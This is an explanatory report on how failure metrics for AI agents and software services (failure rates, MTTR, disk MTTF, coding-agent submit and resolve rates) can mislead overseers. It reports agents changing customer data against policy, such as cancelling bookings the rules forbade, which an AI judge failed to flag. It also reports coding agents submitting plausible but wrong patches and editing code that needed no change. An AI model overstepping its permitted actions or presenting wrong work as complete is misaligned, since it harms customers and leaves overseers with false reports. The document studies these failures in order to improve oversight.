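# How failure metrics for AI agents diverge from what overseers think they measure

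## What it takes to turn agent failure into a number

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, through software tools or in the physical world, to complete a task with limited human direction at each step. Agents handle refund requests, change flight bookings, write code and drive cars. The people responsible for them rarely watch them work and instead rely on rates, such as the share of tasks completed, the share of conversations resolved, or the miles driven between interventions by a safety driver. An operator may use such a rate to decide whether to switch an agent off, and a regulator may use it to decide whether to license one. In this report, an overseer is anyone who makes decisions about an agent based on its reported numbers, from a shift manager to a legislator.

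Every such rate depends on a definition of failure, which may not match what the overseer takes the rate to mean. The overseer wants to know something that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the agent does its job correctly. Measurement researchers call this a construct. An indicator is what somebody records instead, such as whether the agent marked a task as complete. The operational definition is the exact rule that turns recorded events into a number standing for the construct. A criterion is a better measure of the same construct that takes more effort to obtain, such as an expert's review of the finished work, and people use it to check the indicator.

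### The five parts of a failure rate

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 refund requests. The agent crashes on 40, escalates 60 to a person, and reports the other 900 as complete. A careful audit finds that 180 of those 900 are wrong, so the agent handled 720 requests correctly by itself.

| What counts as failure | Tasks | Failure rate | Who might want this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashed | 40 | 4% | An engineer who keeps the service running |
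| The agent did not finish (crashed or escalated) | 100 | 10% | A manager planning how many staff must take over cases |
| The agent crashed or got the result wrong | 220 | 22% | An auditor or regulator worried about harm to customers |
| The agent did anything other than finish correctly alone | 280 | 28% | A buyer comparing the agent with staff who do the whole job |

Each of these figures is arithmetically correct, and a vendor could report any of them as a "failure rate". They differ only in which event they count. The definition of a failure rate has four other parts: the cases in the denominator, the detector that decides whether a failure is recorded, the method for combining repeated runs into one figure, and whether readers take a higher or lower value as good.

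Escalations are hard to classify when choosing which event to count as a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric for reviewing agents' sessions, under which a missing permission or a blocked path does not count against an agent that reports it. Hiding the obstacle or carrying on as though the step had succeeded does count against the agent. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, applies a related idea to customer service agents by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The four possible labels are correct action, missed action, premature commitment (the agent changed data when it should have refused) and correct refusal, which counts as a pass.

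By that logic, the company should separate the escalations that were failures from those that weren't. If the agent had no authority to settle 45 of the 60 requests it escalated, only the other 15 are failures, and the failure rate is 23.5%, which the table doesn't show.

A count of events also gives every event the same weight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleting files. The paper scores how often an agent breaks a constraint separately from how severe the breaches are. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would look fine on average.

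Changing the denominator can change the figure even when the event being counted stays the same. If the company leaves out the escalated tasks, reasoning that the agent never really attempted them, "crashed or wrong" becomes 220 out of 940, or 23.4%. If it looks only at tasks that the agent reported as complete, the error rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%, and the crashes are no longer counted. Such choices are most dangerous when a task's outcome determines whether it is included in the denominator. Im avoids this by using features of the tasks to decide in advance which ones each denominator includes, regardless of how the episode ends.

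The example so far assumes an audit that catches every wrong result. A deployed service usually has no answer key, so it needs another detector, such as an automated test, a second AI model acting as judge, a human reviewer or a complaint channel. Suppose the company relies on complaints, and one in six customers with a wrong refund writes in. It then learns of 30 wrong results instead of 180. The company still defines failure as "crashed or wrong", but its measured failure rate falls to 7%.

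Repeated runs matter because many agents behave differently from one run to the next. If the company runs every task three times, the 22% average failure rate could mean that the same 220 tasks fail on every run, or that every task has an independent 22% chance of failing on each run. If the company counts a task as failed when any of its three runs fails, the rate is 22% in the first situation and about 53% in the second. If it counts a task as failed only when all three runs fail, the rate is still 22% in the first situation but about 1% in the second.

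Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a metric called outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)², then average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the company with 220 permanent failures would score 1, and the company whose tasks all fail 22% of the time would score about 0.31. An overseer can work around permanent failures by keeping the agent away from those tasks, but can't do this when failures are random.

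The three rates can also move in different directions. Suppose an update stops the agent from escalating, so it answers the 60 difficult requests itself and gets half of them wrong. The "did not finish" rate falls from 10% to 4%, which the manager will probably welcome. The "crashed or wrong" rate rises from 22% to 25%. The buyer's figure, which counted every escalation as a failure, falls from 28% to 25%. Whether the update made the agent better depends on how much worse a wrong refund is than an escalation, and none of the three rates includes that judgement.

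### Evidence that a number measures its construct

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they also measure qualities that can't be observed directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a test needs construct validation whenever no single criterion or agreed body of test content fully defines the quality being measured. "Handles refunds properly" is one such quality. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a number as a measure of the construct, meaning the quality in question.

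Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The company's 4% is a good measure of how often its software crashes but a poor measure of how often customers receive the wrong money. It is therefore useful to ask a vendor what its metric is valid for.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this theory to computing. They argue that many documented harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operational definition. They treat validity as a matter of degree, which people support with argument and several kinds of evidence.

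Content evidence concerns whether the definition covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Messick names two ways a measure can fall short. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow, as when a crash count stands for all failure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the score, as would happen if an audit marked a correct refund as wrong because the agent laid out its letter in an unfamiliar way. A single definition can have both defects. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

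Criterion evidence comes from comparing the indicator with an independent measure, the criterion, that is supposed to be better. The criterion may be available now, such as an expert's review of the same tasks, or it may be a later outcome that the indicator should predict, such as refunds that the company has to reverse within a month. But the criterion may be no better than the indicator it checks. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of rigidity that is checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist turns out to have rated a relaxed patient as rigid, partly because the man straightened a desk blotter.

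Human review of agents has the same weakness. When Im and a colleague independently judged whether customer service agents had complied with a written policy, they agreed on 65% of episodes. After meeting to align their criteria, they judged again and agreed on 74%. An imperfect criterion can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but its results proved so much more regular that they stopped treating touch as the criterion.

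Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs that should not agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed why a measure needs both. They reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected the method, or a general impression of the child, far more than courtesy.

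The same check applies to an AI judge that scores agents for correctness. If its scores track the politeness of the agent's messages more closely than the results of an audit, they largely measure politeness. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case with more serious consequences, in which US health systems used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care. Cost also reflects access to care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model they made up only 18% of the people selected for extra help.

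Agreement between two measures can mislead when they share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with scores from another tool that also counts arrests. In the refund example, a complaint count and a satisfaction survey might both look good because most customers never notice they received the wrong amount.

Overseers cannot assume that someone has already done this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems that most software agents run on. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

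### Repeatable and wrong

Repeatability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same value when someone repeats it. Psychologists call this reliability, but engineers use that word for how dependably an agent does its task across repeated runs and varied conditions. Poor repeatability suggests a measurement is flawed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Good repeatability is much weaker evidence that a measurement is sound, because a repeatable measurement can still miss failures. The company can recount the crashes in its log every morning and get 40 every time, but that count doesn't include the 180 wrong refunds.

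For Campbell and Fiske, repeatability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing in nearly the same way, while validity is shown by agreement between attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible.

An experiment by Im shows how widely two failure detectors can disagree. It covered 2,160 episodes in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. One detector was an AI judge, a small language model that read the transcript and returned pass or fail. The other compared the final state of the database with an answer key. When the judge processed the same episode twice, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of episodes. The database comparison failed 1,007 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of those. The agents' failure rate was 46.6% according to the database comparison and 4.4% according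 to the judge.

Disagreement between the detectors does not show which one is wrong, so Im and the colleague labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automated verdict, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The database comparison matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 81.8% of cases, and the judge matched them in 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. It passed all 11 sampled episodes in which the agent had changed a customer's data against policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel. These conversations could end politely, and the judge's input did not include the correct final state.

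A stronger model, the 2026 reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Its errors were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the humans had found entirely correct. A company that made the same change would report a much higher failure rate even though its agent had not changed.

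Adding more judges of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the general point that raters who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Agents can also be consistently wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a coding agent that submits a plausible fix on every run but never a correct one.

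### How a metric and its construct come apart

A metric is misspecified when its definition leaves out cases that belong to the construct or includes cases that don't. The "did not finish" rate of 10% is misspecified as a measure of whether customers get the right refund, because it leaves out 180 wrong results and includes escalations that may have ended well. It could still show whether failures were increasing or decreasing if wrong results and unfinished tasks rose and fell together, although it would understate how many there were.

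A metric is inverted when, over some range, it improves while the construct it is meant to measure gets worse. The "did not finish" rate became inverted when an update led the agent to guess instead of escalating. Inversion is the more dangerous fault because an overseer who acts on the trend will reward the deterioration. Calling a metric inverted requires naming the construct, since the same update was a real improvement for the buyer who regards every escalation as a failure.

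A redefinition changes the rule behind a metric but keeps its name. If the company reports 28% in March, stops counting escalations, and reports 22% in April, its "failure rate" has fallen by six percentage points even though the agent hasn't changed. The redefinition is silent if nobody tells readers about it. The new rule may well be better, but comparing April's rate with March's is misleading.

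Anyone with the log can catch a miscalculation by redoing the division. If the company says it counts crashed or wrong results out of all tasks and reports 20%, a recalculation might show that the correct figure is 22%. Recalculating doesn't help with a misspecified metric, because it produces the same misleading value every time. It also doesn't reveal a redefinition unless the person checking applies the old rule to the new data.

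Deliberate gaming also differs in that someone must act to move the number without improving what it stands for. A team leader who has staff log crashes as escalations is gaming the crash rate. Gaming often exploits a misspecified definition, and redefining a metric can itself be gaming. But honest people produce all three kinds of divergence. The company may have stopped counting escalations because it sensibly concluded that an agent should hand over cases it has no authority to settle.

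Many discussions of bad metrics start with Goodhart's law, usually in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind arises whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone. The extremal kind arises when hard optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old correlation no longer holds.

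Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model Goodhart's law mathematically. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and represent optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a rising threshold. What happens to the goal depends on how G and ξ vary. If both follow normal distributions and G varies more than ξ, the correlation between M and G fades among the top scores, but the average value of G keeps rising. They call this the benign form. For example, if G has a variance of 3, ξ has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the average value of G rises by about three quarters of a point for each point added to a high threshold. In the weak form, the average value of G stays below a ceiling that is lower than G's maximum.

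In the strong form of Goodhart's law, the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure climbs. In the model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), this happens when extreme discrepancies between measure and goal are much likelier than extreme values of the goal, and when large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. Very high scores then come almost entirely from error. The paper describes the strong form as a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top values of the measure, which is an inverted metric in the sense above.

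Much of what goes wrong with failure rates happens even when no person or training process is optimizing them, unlike in the cases above. When the company first computed its crash rate of 4%, before anyone had a target to meet, the figure already left out 180 wrong refunds. A redefinition can also change a figure overnight while the agent and everyone around it behave as before. Removing the incentive to look good would not correct either problem.

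## Mean time to recovery and other software reliability metrics that misled

Software companies used mean time to recovery (MTTR) as a standard failure metric for their services long before they had agents. MTTR is the average length of an incident, a period when a service is down or working badly. Managers watch the trend to judge whether operations are improving or whether a new tool was worth its price.

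Mean time to recovery (MTTR) came from factories. Courtney Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, describes production lines where the same parts broke in the same ways and took a predictable time to repair. She also collected current claims from the software industry that MTTR captures incident severity, system resilience, team agility and customer satisfaction. Those are four different constructs, and a single average can't measure them all.

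### When the clock starts and stops

The R in MTTR can stand for repair, recover, restore, resolve or mitigate, and even companies that choose the same word may measure different intervals. Suppose a fault starts turning customers away at 10:20. An alert goes off at 10:35, and an engineer begins the repair at 10:50. Customers can use the service again at 11:10, and at 11:30 the engineer confirms that everything is healthy.

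IBM's *What is mean time to repair (MTTR)?* counts from the failure until the system is fully functional, which gives 70 minutes. Coralogix's *What Is MTTR?* also uses MTTR to mean "mean time to repair" but starts the clock when hands-on work begins, which gives 40 minutes. Datadog's *What Is MTTR?* counts from detection until service is restored, which gives 35 minutes. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* counts from the start of customer impact until it is mitigated, which gives 50 minutes.

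The choice affects the trend as well as the level. Suppose better monitoring triggers the alert earlier, at 10:25, and customers get their service back at 11:05. Their outage shrinks from 50 minutes to 45, but the time from detection to restoration grows from 35 minutes to 40, so a metric that starts at detection gets worse even though the outage is shorter.

GitLab's "mean" time to recovery is a median over the last 30 days. If nobody has recorded when customer impact began, GitLab uses the time at which someone declared the incident. That is usually later, so the incident looks shorter than it was.

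### Why the average is unstable

Suppose a team has ten incidents in a month, nine lasting 10 minutes and one lasting two hours. Its MTTR is 21 minutes. The next month it prevents eight of the short incidents and nothing else changes. Total downtime falls from 210 minutes to 130, but MTTR rises to 65 minutes. A manager who looked only at MTTR would think operations had become three times worse.

The 21-minute MTTR also understates the outages customers experienced in the first month, because a long outage affects more of them than a short one. Brooker (2026) says the gap between MTTR and clients' experience is proportional to Var(X)/E[X], the variance of the recovery times divided by their mean. If traffic is steady and we count the full length of the outage each customer runs into, the gap equals that ratio. Here the variance is 1,089 and the mean is 21, so the gap is about 52 minutes, and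 the average affected customer ran into an outage of about 73 minutes.

Real recovery times are often more uneven than this. Brooker attributes this partly to engineers having robust, well-known solutions for the simple failures, while the longer outages remain hard to solve. *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analyses incidents published by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The four longest lasted 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. All four concerned billing, and the analysis excludes billing incidents. The exclusion is sensible, but it has a large effect on the average, because a single incident of 223 days, averaged with 999 others, adds more than five hours to the mean.

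In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested whether MTTR could detect an improvement that he knew was there. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) He used incident data from three companies and a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times to see how its results vary. Nash later ran the same kind of experiment, and her account sets out the steps:

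1. Take the durations of a company's real incidents.
2. Form a control group from them, and an experimental group in which every incident is 10% shorter, as if the company had bought a tool that always works.
3. Calculate the MTTR of each group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat with new random samples, and record how often the difference reveals the improvement.

The results did not cluster tightly around a 10% improvement, as they would have if MTTR were a good guide. The table's incident counts come from Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) and its results from Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, both of which took these figures from Davidovič's report.

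| Company | Incidents in the data | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations in which MTTR looked worse | Simulations in which MTTR improved by 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At companies A and B, a manager who trusted MTTR would have concluded, about two times in five, that a working product had made things worse. The last column is harder to interpret because 15 minutes may be a much larger share of one company's average than of another's.

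More data helps, but slowly. If the standard deviation of the incident durations equals their mean, a team would need roughly 700 incidents without the tool and 700 with it for a real 10% improvement to show up as a lower MTTR 97.5% of the time. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, it would need roughly 2,800 of each. Nash points out that a team can get more MTTR data only by having more incidents.

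Davidovič concluded that MTTR is poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis for incidents in live services. The simulation supports this for modest improvements at a single company, but the effect of a tool that shortened every outage by 90% would be much easier to detect.

### What the incident database adds

Nash's work extends the evidence beyond three companies. She runs the Verica Open Incident Database (the VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures, from social media posts to full retrospectives. It held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations in March 2022 and later grew to more than 10,000. Nash found the same lopsided pattern of durations in every company's data she examined. When she ran the simulation on several companies, many runs showed the imaginary tool slowing recovery, and many others overstated its benefit. The company with the most stable result had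 thousands of incidents, and even its MTTR was sometimes wrong.

Nash also questions the durations themselves. People decide when an incident began and ended, often afterwards, and some records even have a negative duration.

Her 2022 report compared duration with severity. Silicon UK quotes her as surprised to find "no relationship between the length of an incident and how 'bad ...". If that holds generally, MTTR would be a poor measure of harm even with unlimited data and perfect timestamps. This finding is weaker evidence than the simulation, though, because the VOID contains only incidents that companies chose to publish, and they may leave out minor incidents or their most embarrassing ones.

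### The defence of MTTR, and the alternatives

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, defends MTTR as useful for industry-wide research but warns that it can mislead. This is compatible with Davidovič's result, because a survey of many organisations can average out noise that would dominate one company's figures, and may compare teams whose recovery times differ by much more than 10%.

The best-known research of this kind comes from DORA, a programme that has studied software teams since 2014. Harvey (2026) reports in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that in the first year, MTTR varied together with how often teams released software and how quickly they got changes into use. The researchers treated all three as indicators of a single construct, "IT performance". This correlation is convergent evidence for MTTR as one part of a description of many teams, but it doesn't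 show that a team whose MTTR fell this quarter has improved.

Practitioners still disagree about whether to report MTTR. In a Google podcast (2026), Colette Alexander, president of the Resilience in Software Foundation, objected that a keynote at that year's SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, had brought the metric back. She argued that a three-week incident may barely affect a business, while a ten-minute one may do it serious damage. Steve McGhee, the host, agreed that the metric made no sense but saw some value in presenting it to people who still base decisions on it, as long as a discussion followed.

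The easiest fix is to keep MTTR and report it better. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends choosing one meaning for the R, defining when the clock starts and stops, separating incidents by severity, and publishing the median and 90th percentile alongside the mean. The median is much steadier than the mean because it ignores how long the longest outages last. In the month with nine short incidents and one long one, the median is 10 minutes whether the long one lasts two hours or two weeks. Brooker dislikes trimmed averages for the same reason, since long outages dominate what customers experience. GitLab addresses this by reporting its median alongside a count of incidents that took more than an hour to mitigate.

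A larger change is to measure the service instead of timing incidents. A service level objective is a target for what customers receive, for instance that 99.9% of requests succeed within a second. Measuring against it uses every request, which provides far more data than a list of incidents, and nobody has to decide when an incident began. Nash recommends combining these objectives with evidence about how people work: how many people and teams an incident involved, and which near misses somebody caught in time. She believes companies that study incidents this way have an advantage, but says she has no data to prove it. Drawing on their work at Datadog, de Vesine and Luck (2025) add in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that engineers can't simply tell a business to stop measuring, so they need to offer an alternative.

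### How DORA changed its recovery metric

In 2023, DORA itself dropped its general measure of recovery time, which had covered any failure, whether caused by a new software version or a power cut at a data centre. The researchers wanted to know how well teams deliver software, so outages with outside causes added construct-irrelevant variance. They narrowed the question to recovery from a failed deployment, meaning a release that damages the service, and renamed the metric "failed deployment recovery time". In 2024, the programme also moved it from its stability metrics to its throughput metrics.

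DORA changed the metric's name along with the rule and explained why. The old meaning survived elsewhere. IBM describes failed deployment recovery time as "also called" mean time to recovery. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy, still listed "mean time to restore (MTTR)" among the DORA metrics when it recommended them in April 2026. A reader who compares an old MTTR with a new recovery time may therefore be comparing all outages with only those that a release caused.

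The new name did not settle when to start measuring either. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, the documentation for a tool that calculates these metrics, gives an example in which a deployment finishes at 10:00 and causes an incident at 10:20, and service returns to normal at 11:00. DevLake counts from the deployment and gets an hour, while counting from the incident would give 40 minutes.

### Ten questions to ask about a software metric

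Asking what a metric is for before calculating it exposes most of these problems. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, proposed ten questions for that purpose, the ninth of which is about construct validity. The answers for MTTR below draw on the evidence above.

| Kaner and Bond's question | Answer for MTTR |
|---|---|
| 1. What is its purpose? | Often to judge tools, teams and trends. The higher the stakes, the more validation it needs. |
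| 2. What is its scope? | Anything from one service over a month to a whole company over years. A wider scope mixes less comparable incidents. |
| 3. What attribute should it measure? | Users variously name speed of response, harm to customers and resilience. |
| 4. What is the attribute's natural scale? | Minutes, for speed of response. Resilience has no agreed scale. |
| 5. How much does the attribute vary naturally? | Enormously, from minutes to months. |
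| 6. What are the metric and the instrument? | An average of the gaps between two timestamps, some of which people enter by hand. |
| 7. What is the metric's natural scale? | A ratio scale for time: 60 minutes is twice 30. It need not mean twice the harm. |
| 8. How much do readings vary? | They shift with each person's view of when an incident began and ended. |
| 9. How does the attribute relate to the metric? | Loosely. Preventing short incidents makes MTTR rise. |
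| 10. What side effects will it have? | Teams can improve the figure by declaring incidents late or closing them early. |

Kaner and Bond disputed IEEE 1061, an engineering standard that exempted "direct" metrics from validation and gave mean time to failure (MTTF) as an example. They questioned each word in the name. If a program rarely fails for experts and often fails for beginners, the mean may not match any user's experience. An MTTF of two weeks is appalling for someone who uses the program ten minutes a day and less bad for someone who never switches it off. "To failure" could refer to the first failure or to the gap between failures. A failure could be a crash, lost data or a missing comma in a help message.

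### Disks that failed more often than their datasheets implied

Makers of computer disks advertised a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours. A million hours is 114 years, but the figure describes the failure rate of a large population of disks, not how long one disk will last. With 8,760 hours in a year, an MTTF of a million hours implies that about 0.88% of the disks will fail each year. In *Disk failures in the real world*, Schroeder and Gibson compared the advertised figures with replacement records for about 100,000 disks at supercomputing sites and internet companies. Customers replaced an average of 3.01% a year, 3.4 times the 0.88% rate. The rate for individual groups of disks ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%.

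Part of the gap arises because customers and disk makers test for failure differently. Customers replace a disk when it fails their own test, which may be strict because keeping a bad disk can cost more than buying a new one. One maker found no fault in 43% of the disks that customers returned. Schroeder and Gibson therefore reduced the replacement rates by 43%, but most were still more than twice the datasheet rate.

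Other causes must account for the rest. Disk makers estimate failure rates partly from accelerated stress tests, which assume certain temperatures and workloads. A single MTTF also hides ageing. In one system, the disk replacement rate nearly doubled from the first year to the second. In the fourth and fifth years it was 7 to 10 times what the datasheet implied, although the disks were still within their nominal lifetime.

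The field records were also incomplete. One customer replaced 11,000 disks after a lubricant broke down, and those replacements aren't counted as failures in its records.

### What carries over to agents

An agent that handles refunds may complete thousands of tasks a week, so its overseers often don't face the shortage of data that undermines MTTR. Pass-or-fail results also have limited variance. By the same rough calculation, about 2,600 tasks before a change and 2,600 after it would be enough to show a failure rate falling from 22% to 19.8%.

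That calculation assumes that tasks fail independently. Disks did not fail independently. In one system, the number of replacements in one week had a correlation of 0.72 with the number in the next. Agents that run on the same model probably share faults too, because one bad update can affect every conversation at once. A thousand tasks may then provide much less information than a thousand independent tasks would. Data also becomes scarce again when an overseer measures rare and expensive failures. The money lost per failure, or the hours staff spend repairing the damage, can be as uneven as the length of outages.

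Detection is a bigger problem for agents than for services. Alarms and angry customers eventually reveal most outages, but if an agent issues a wrong refund and nobody notices, the error has no recovery time, so an average "time to correct an error" leaves it out.

The disagreement between disk makers and their customers applies most directly to AI agents, because a vendor's tests and a buyer's records can give very different failure rates for the same agent. Agent buyers face an extra difficulty because the vendor can replace the underlying model after the sale.

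Companies are also starting to use MTTR to measure agents that respond to incidents. PagerDuty, which sells such agents, reports that one customer, ResultsCX, cut its resolution time from 40 minutes to 2 with automated diagnostics. A 95% fall is unlikely to be noise unless the figures come from only a handful of incidents, but a buyer would still need to know which incidents they cover, when the clock starts, and how often the same fault came back. An agent that restarts a service in two minutes without fixing the cause would score as well as one that fixes the cause in the same time.

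## Coding agents: submitted patches, passing tests and correct fixes

A coding agent that repairs software receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and returns a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the bug. The overseer wants to know whether the agent fixed it. The easiest thing to check is whether the agent submitted a patch at all. Running tests on the patch takes more effort, and asking the software's maintainers whether they would accept it takes the most. Researchers have used all three measures on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

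The original SWE-bench (2023) takes each task from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests on the agent's patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

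In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The company wanted the scores for safety decisions as well as product comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of one of the risk levels the company assigns to its models.

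### Submit rate and resolve rate

Mehta ran four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five projects. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 250 runs per model. All four used the same simple program for issuing commands, with a limit of 250 steps per run. The submit rate is the share of runs in which the agent returned a non-empty patch. The resolve rate is the share of runs in which the patch passed all the tests. Mehta treats the submit rate as the indicator and the resolve rate as the criterion. The last column below shows the resolve rate divided by the submit rate.

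| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Share of submitted patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |

GPT-5 has a perfect submit rate but resolves fewer than half of its tasks. The models also rank differently on the two metrics. The two models with the highest submit rates have the two lowest resolve rates, and Gemini, which has the lowest submit rate, resolves more tasks than GPT-5.

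Mehta resampled the results 1,000 times to test how stable these rankings are. GPT-5 came first by submit rate in 98% of the samples, and Claude came first by resolve rate in all of them. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in resolve rate is less secure than the paper's emphasis on it suggests, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (42% to 56% for Gemini and 36% to 52% for GPT-5). It is safer to conclude that Gemini did not visibly trail GPT-5 in resolve rate, even though its submit rate was 30 points lower.

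Serious leaderboards already report test results, as Mehta accepts, so one might object that submit rate is a straw man. Mehta replies that a company using agents on its own code rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix, so it watches whether the agent returned a patch or finished its run. This is plausible, but the study doesn't survey what companies watch. Mehta also replies that leaderboards usually report a single attempt per task, which is a noisy estimate. That is a fair complaint about repeatability, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone relies on submit rate.

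### Silent semantic failure

Mehta classes a task as a silent semantic failure when the agent submits a patch on all five runs and none of the patches passes. The failure is silent because there is no crash or empty patch to alert anyone, and semantic because the code is well formed but does the wrong thing. Of 50 tasks, Llama 4 had 33 such failures, GPT-5 had 19, Claude 7 and Gemini 4.

The silent semantic failure rate is the share of a model's failing runs that come from these tasks. GPT-5 failed 139 of its 250 runs. Its 19 silent failures, at five runs each, account for 95 of those, or 68%. The same calculation gives 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude and 16% for Gemini.

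Mehta describes the 68% as the share of failures that monitoring based on submissions can't see. For GPT-5, such monitoring would have missed all 139 failures, because the model submitted a patch on every run. The 68% is more useful as the share of failures that repeated runs would not have exposed either. These failures came from the 19 silent failures, the tasks on which all five attempts were wrong. The other 44 failing runs came from tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once, so a few more attempts could have produced a correct patch to compare with the wrong one.

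In one task, tables in Astropy, a library for astronomers, silently converted one kind of array into another, and the developers fixed the problem by deleting the conversion. Claude interpreted the task as adding a warning while keeping the old behaviour, and it submitted a failing patch on all five runs. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way but took only 7 steps, compared with 30 to 50 for Claude.

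Mehta argues that most silent failures come from a consistent misreading rather than random error. The paper partly bases this on the finding that wrong patches for the same task resemble one another much more than patches for unrelated tasks do. This is weak evidence because any two patches for the same bug will probably edit the same part of the code. The results of repeated runs are better evidence. For almost every task, the five runs either all succeeded or all failed, which would be very unlikely if each run had the same moderate chance of failing.

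Two changes to the agents' instructions did little to help. When the agent had to explain its understanding of the bug before editing anything, GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its resolve rate was 44.0%, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

In one of Mehta's case studies, Gemini attempted a task from the plotting library Matplotlib five times. Each time, it repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps, without editing a file. Mehta says that Gemini fails "honestly", by abstaining, but these runs aren't evidence that the model knew it couldn't fix the bug. An overseer may still prefer no patch to a wrong one because a missing patch is easy to notice.

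### Bugs that no longer existed

Mehta also tested whether agents can tell when there is nothing to fix. For 10 of the tasks, the correct patch was already in place, but the agent still received the original bug report. It should have tried to reproduce the bug, found that it was gone and submitted nothing. Each model had five runs per task, or 50 in total.

All four models edited code that was already correct on most of their runs (60% to 90%). Only GPT-5 often abstained cleanly, doing so on 40% of its runs. On these tasks, a dashboard of submit rates would count each needless edit as a completed task and each correct abstention as a failure. The submit rate would therefore fall if an agent learned to leave working code alone.

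The experiment counts any non-empty patch as a false action, so an agent that added a useful test would get the same label as one that broke a working function. The 60% to 90% figure therefore measures unnecessary edits, and the share that did damage could be much smaller.

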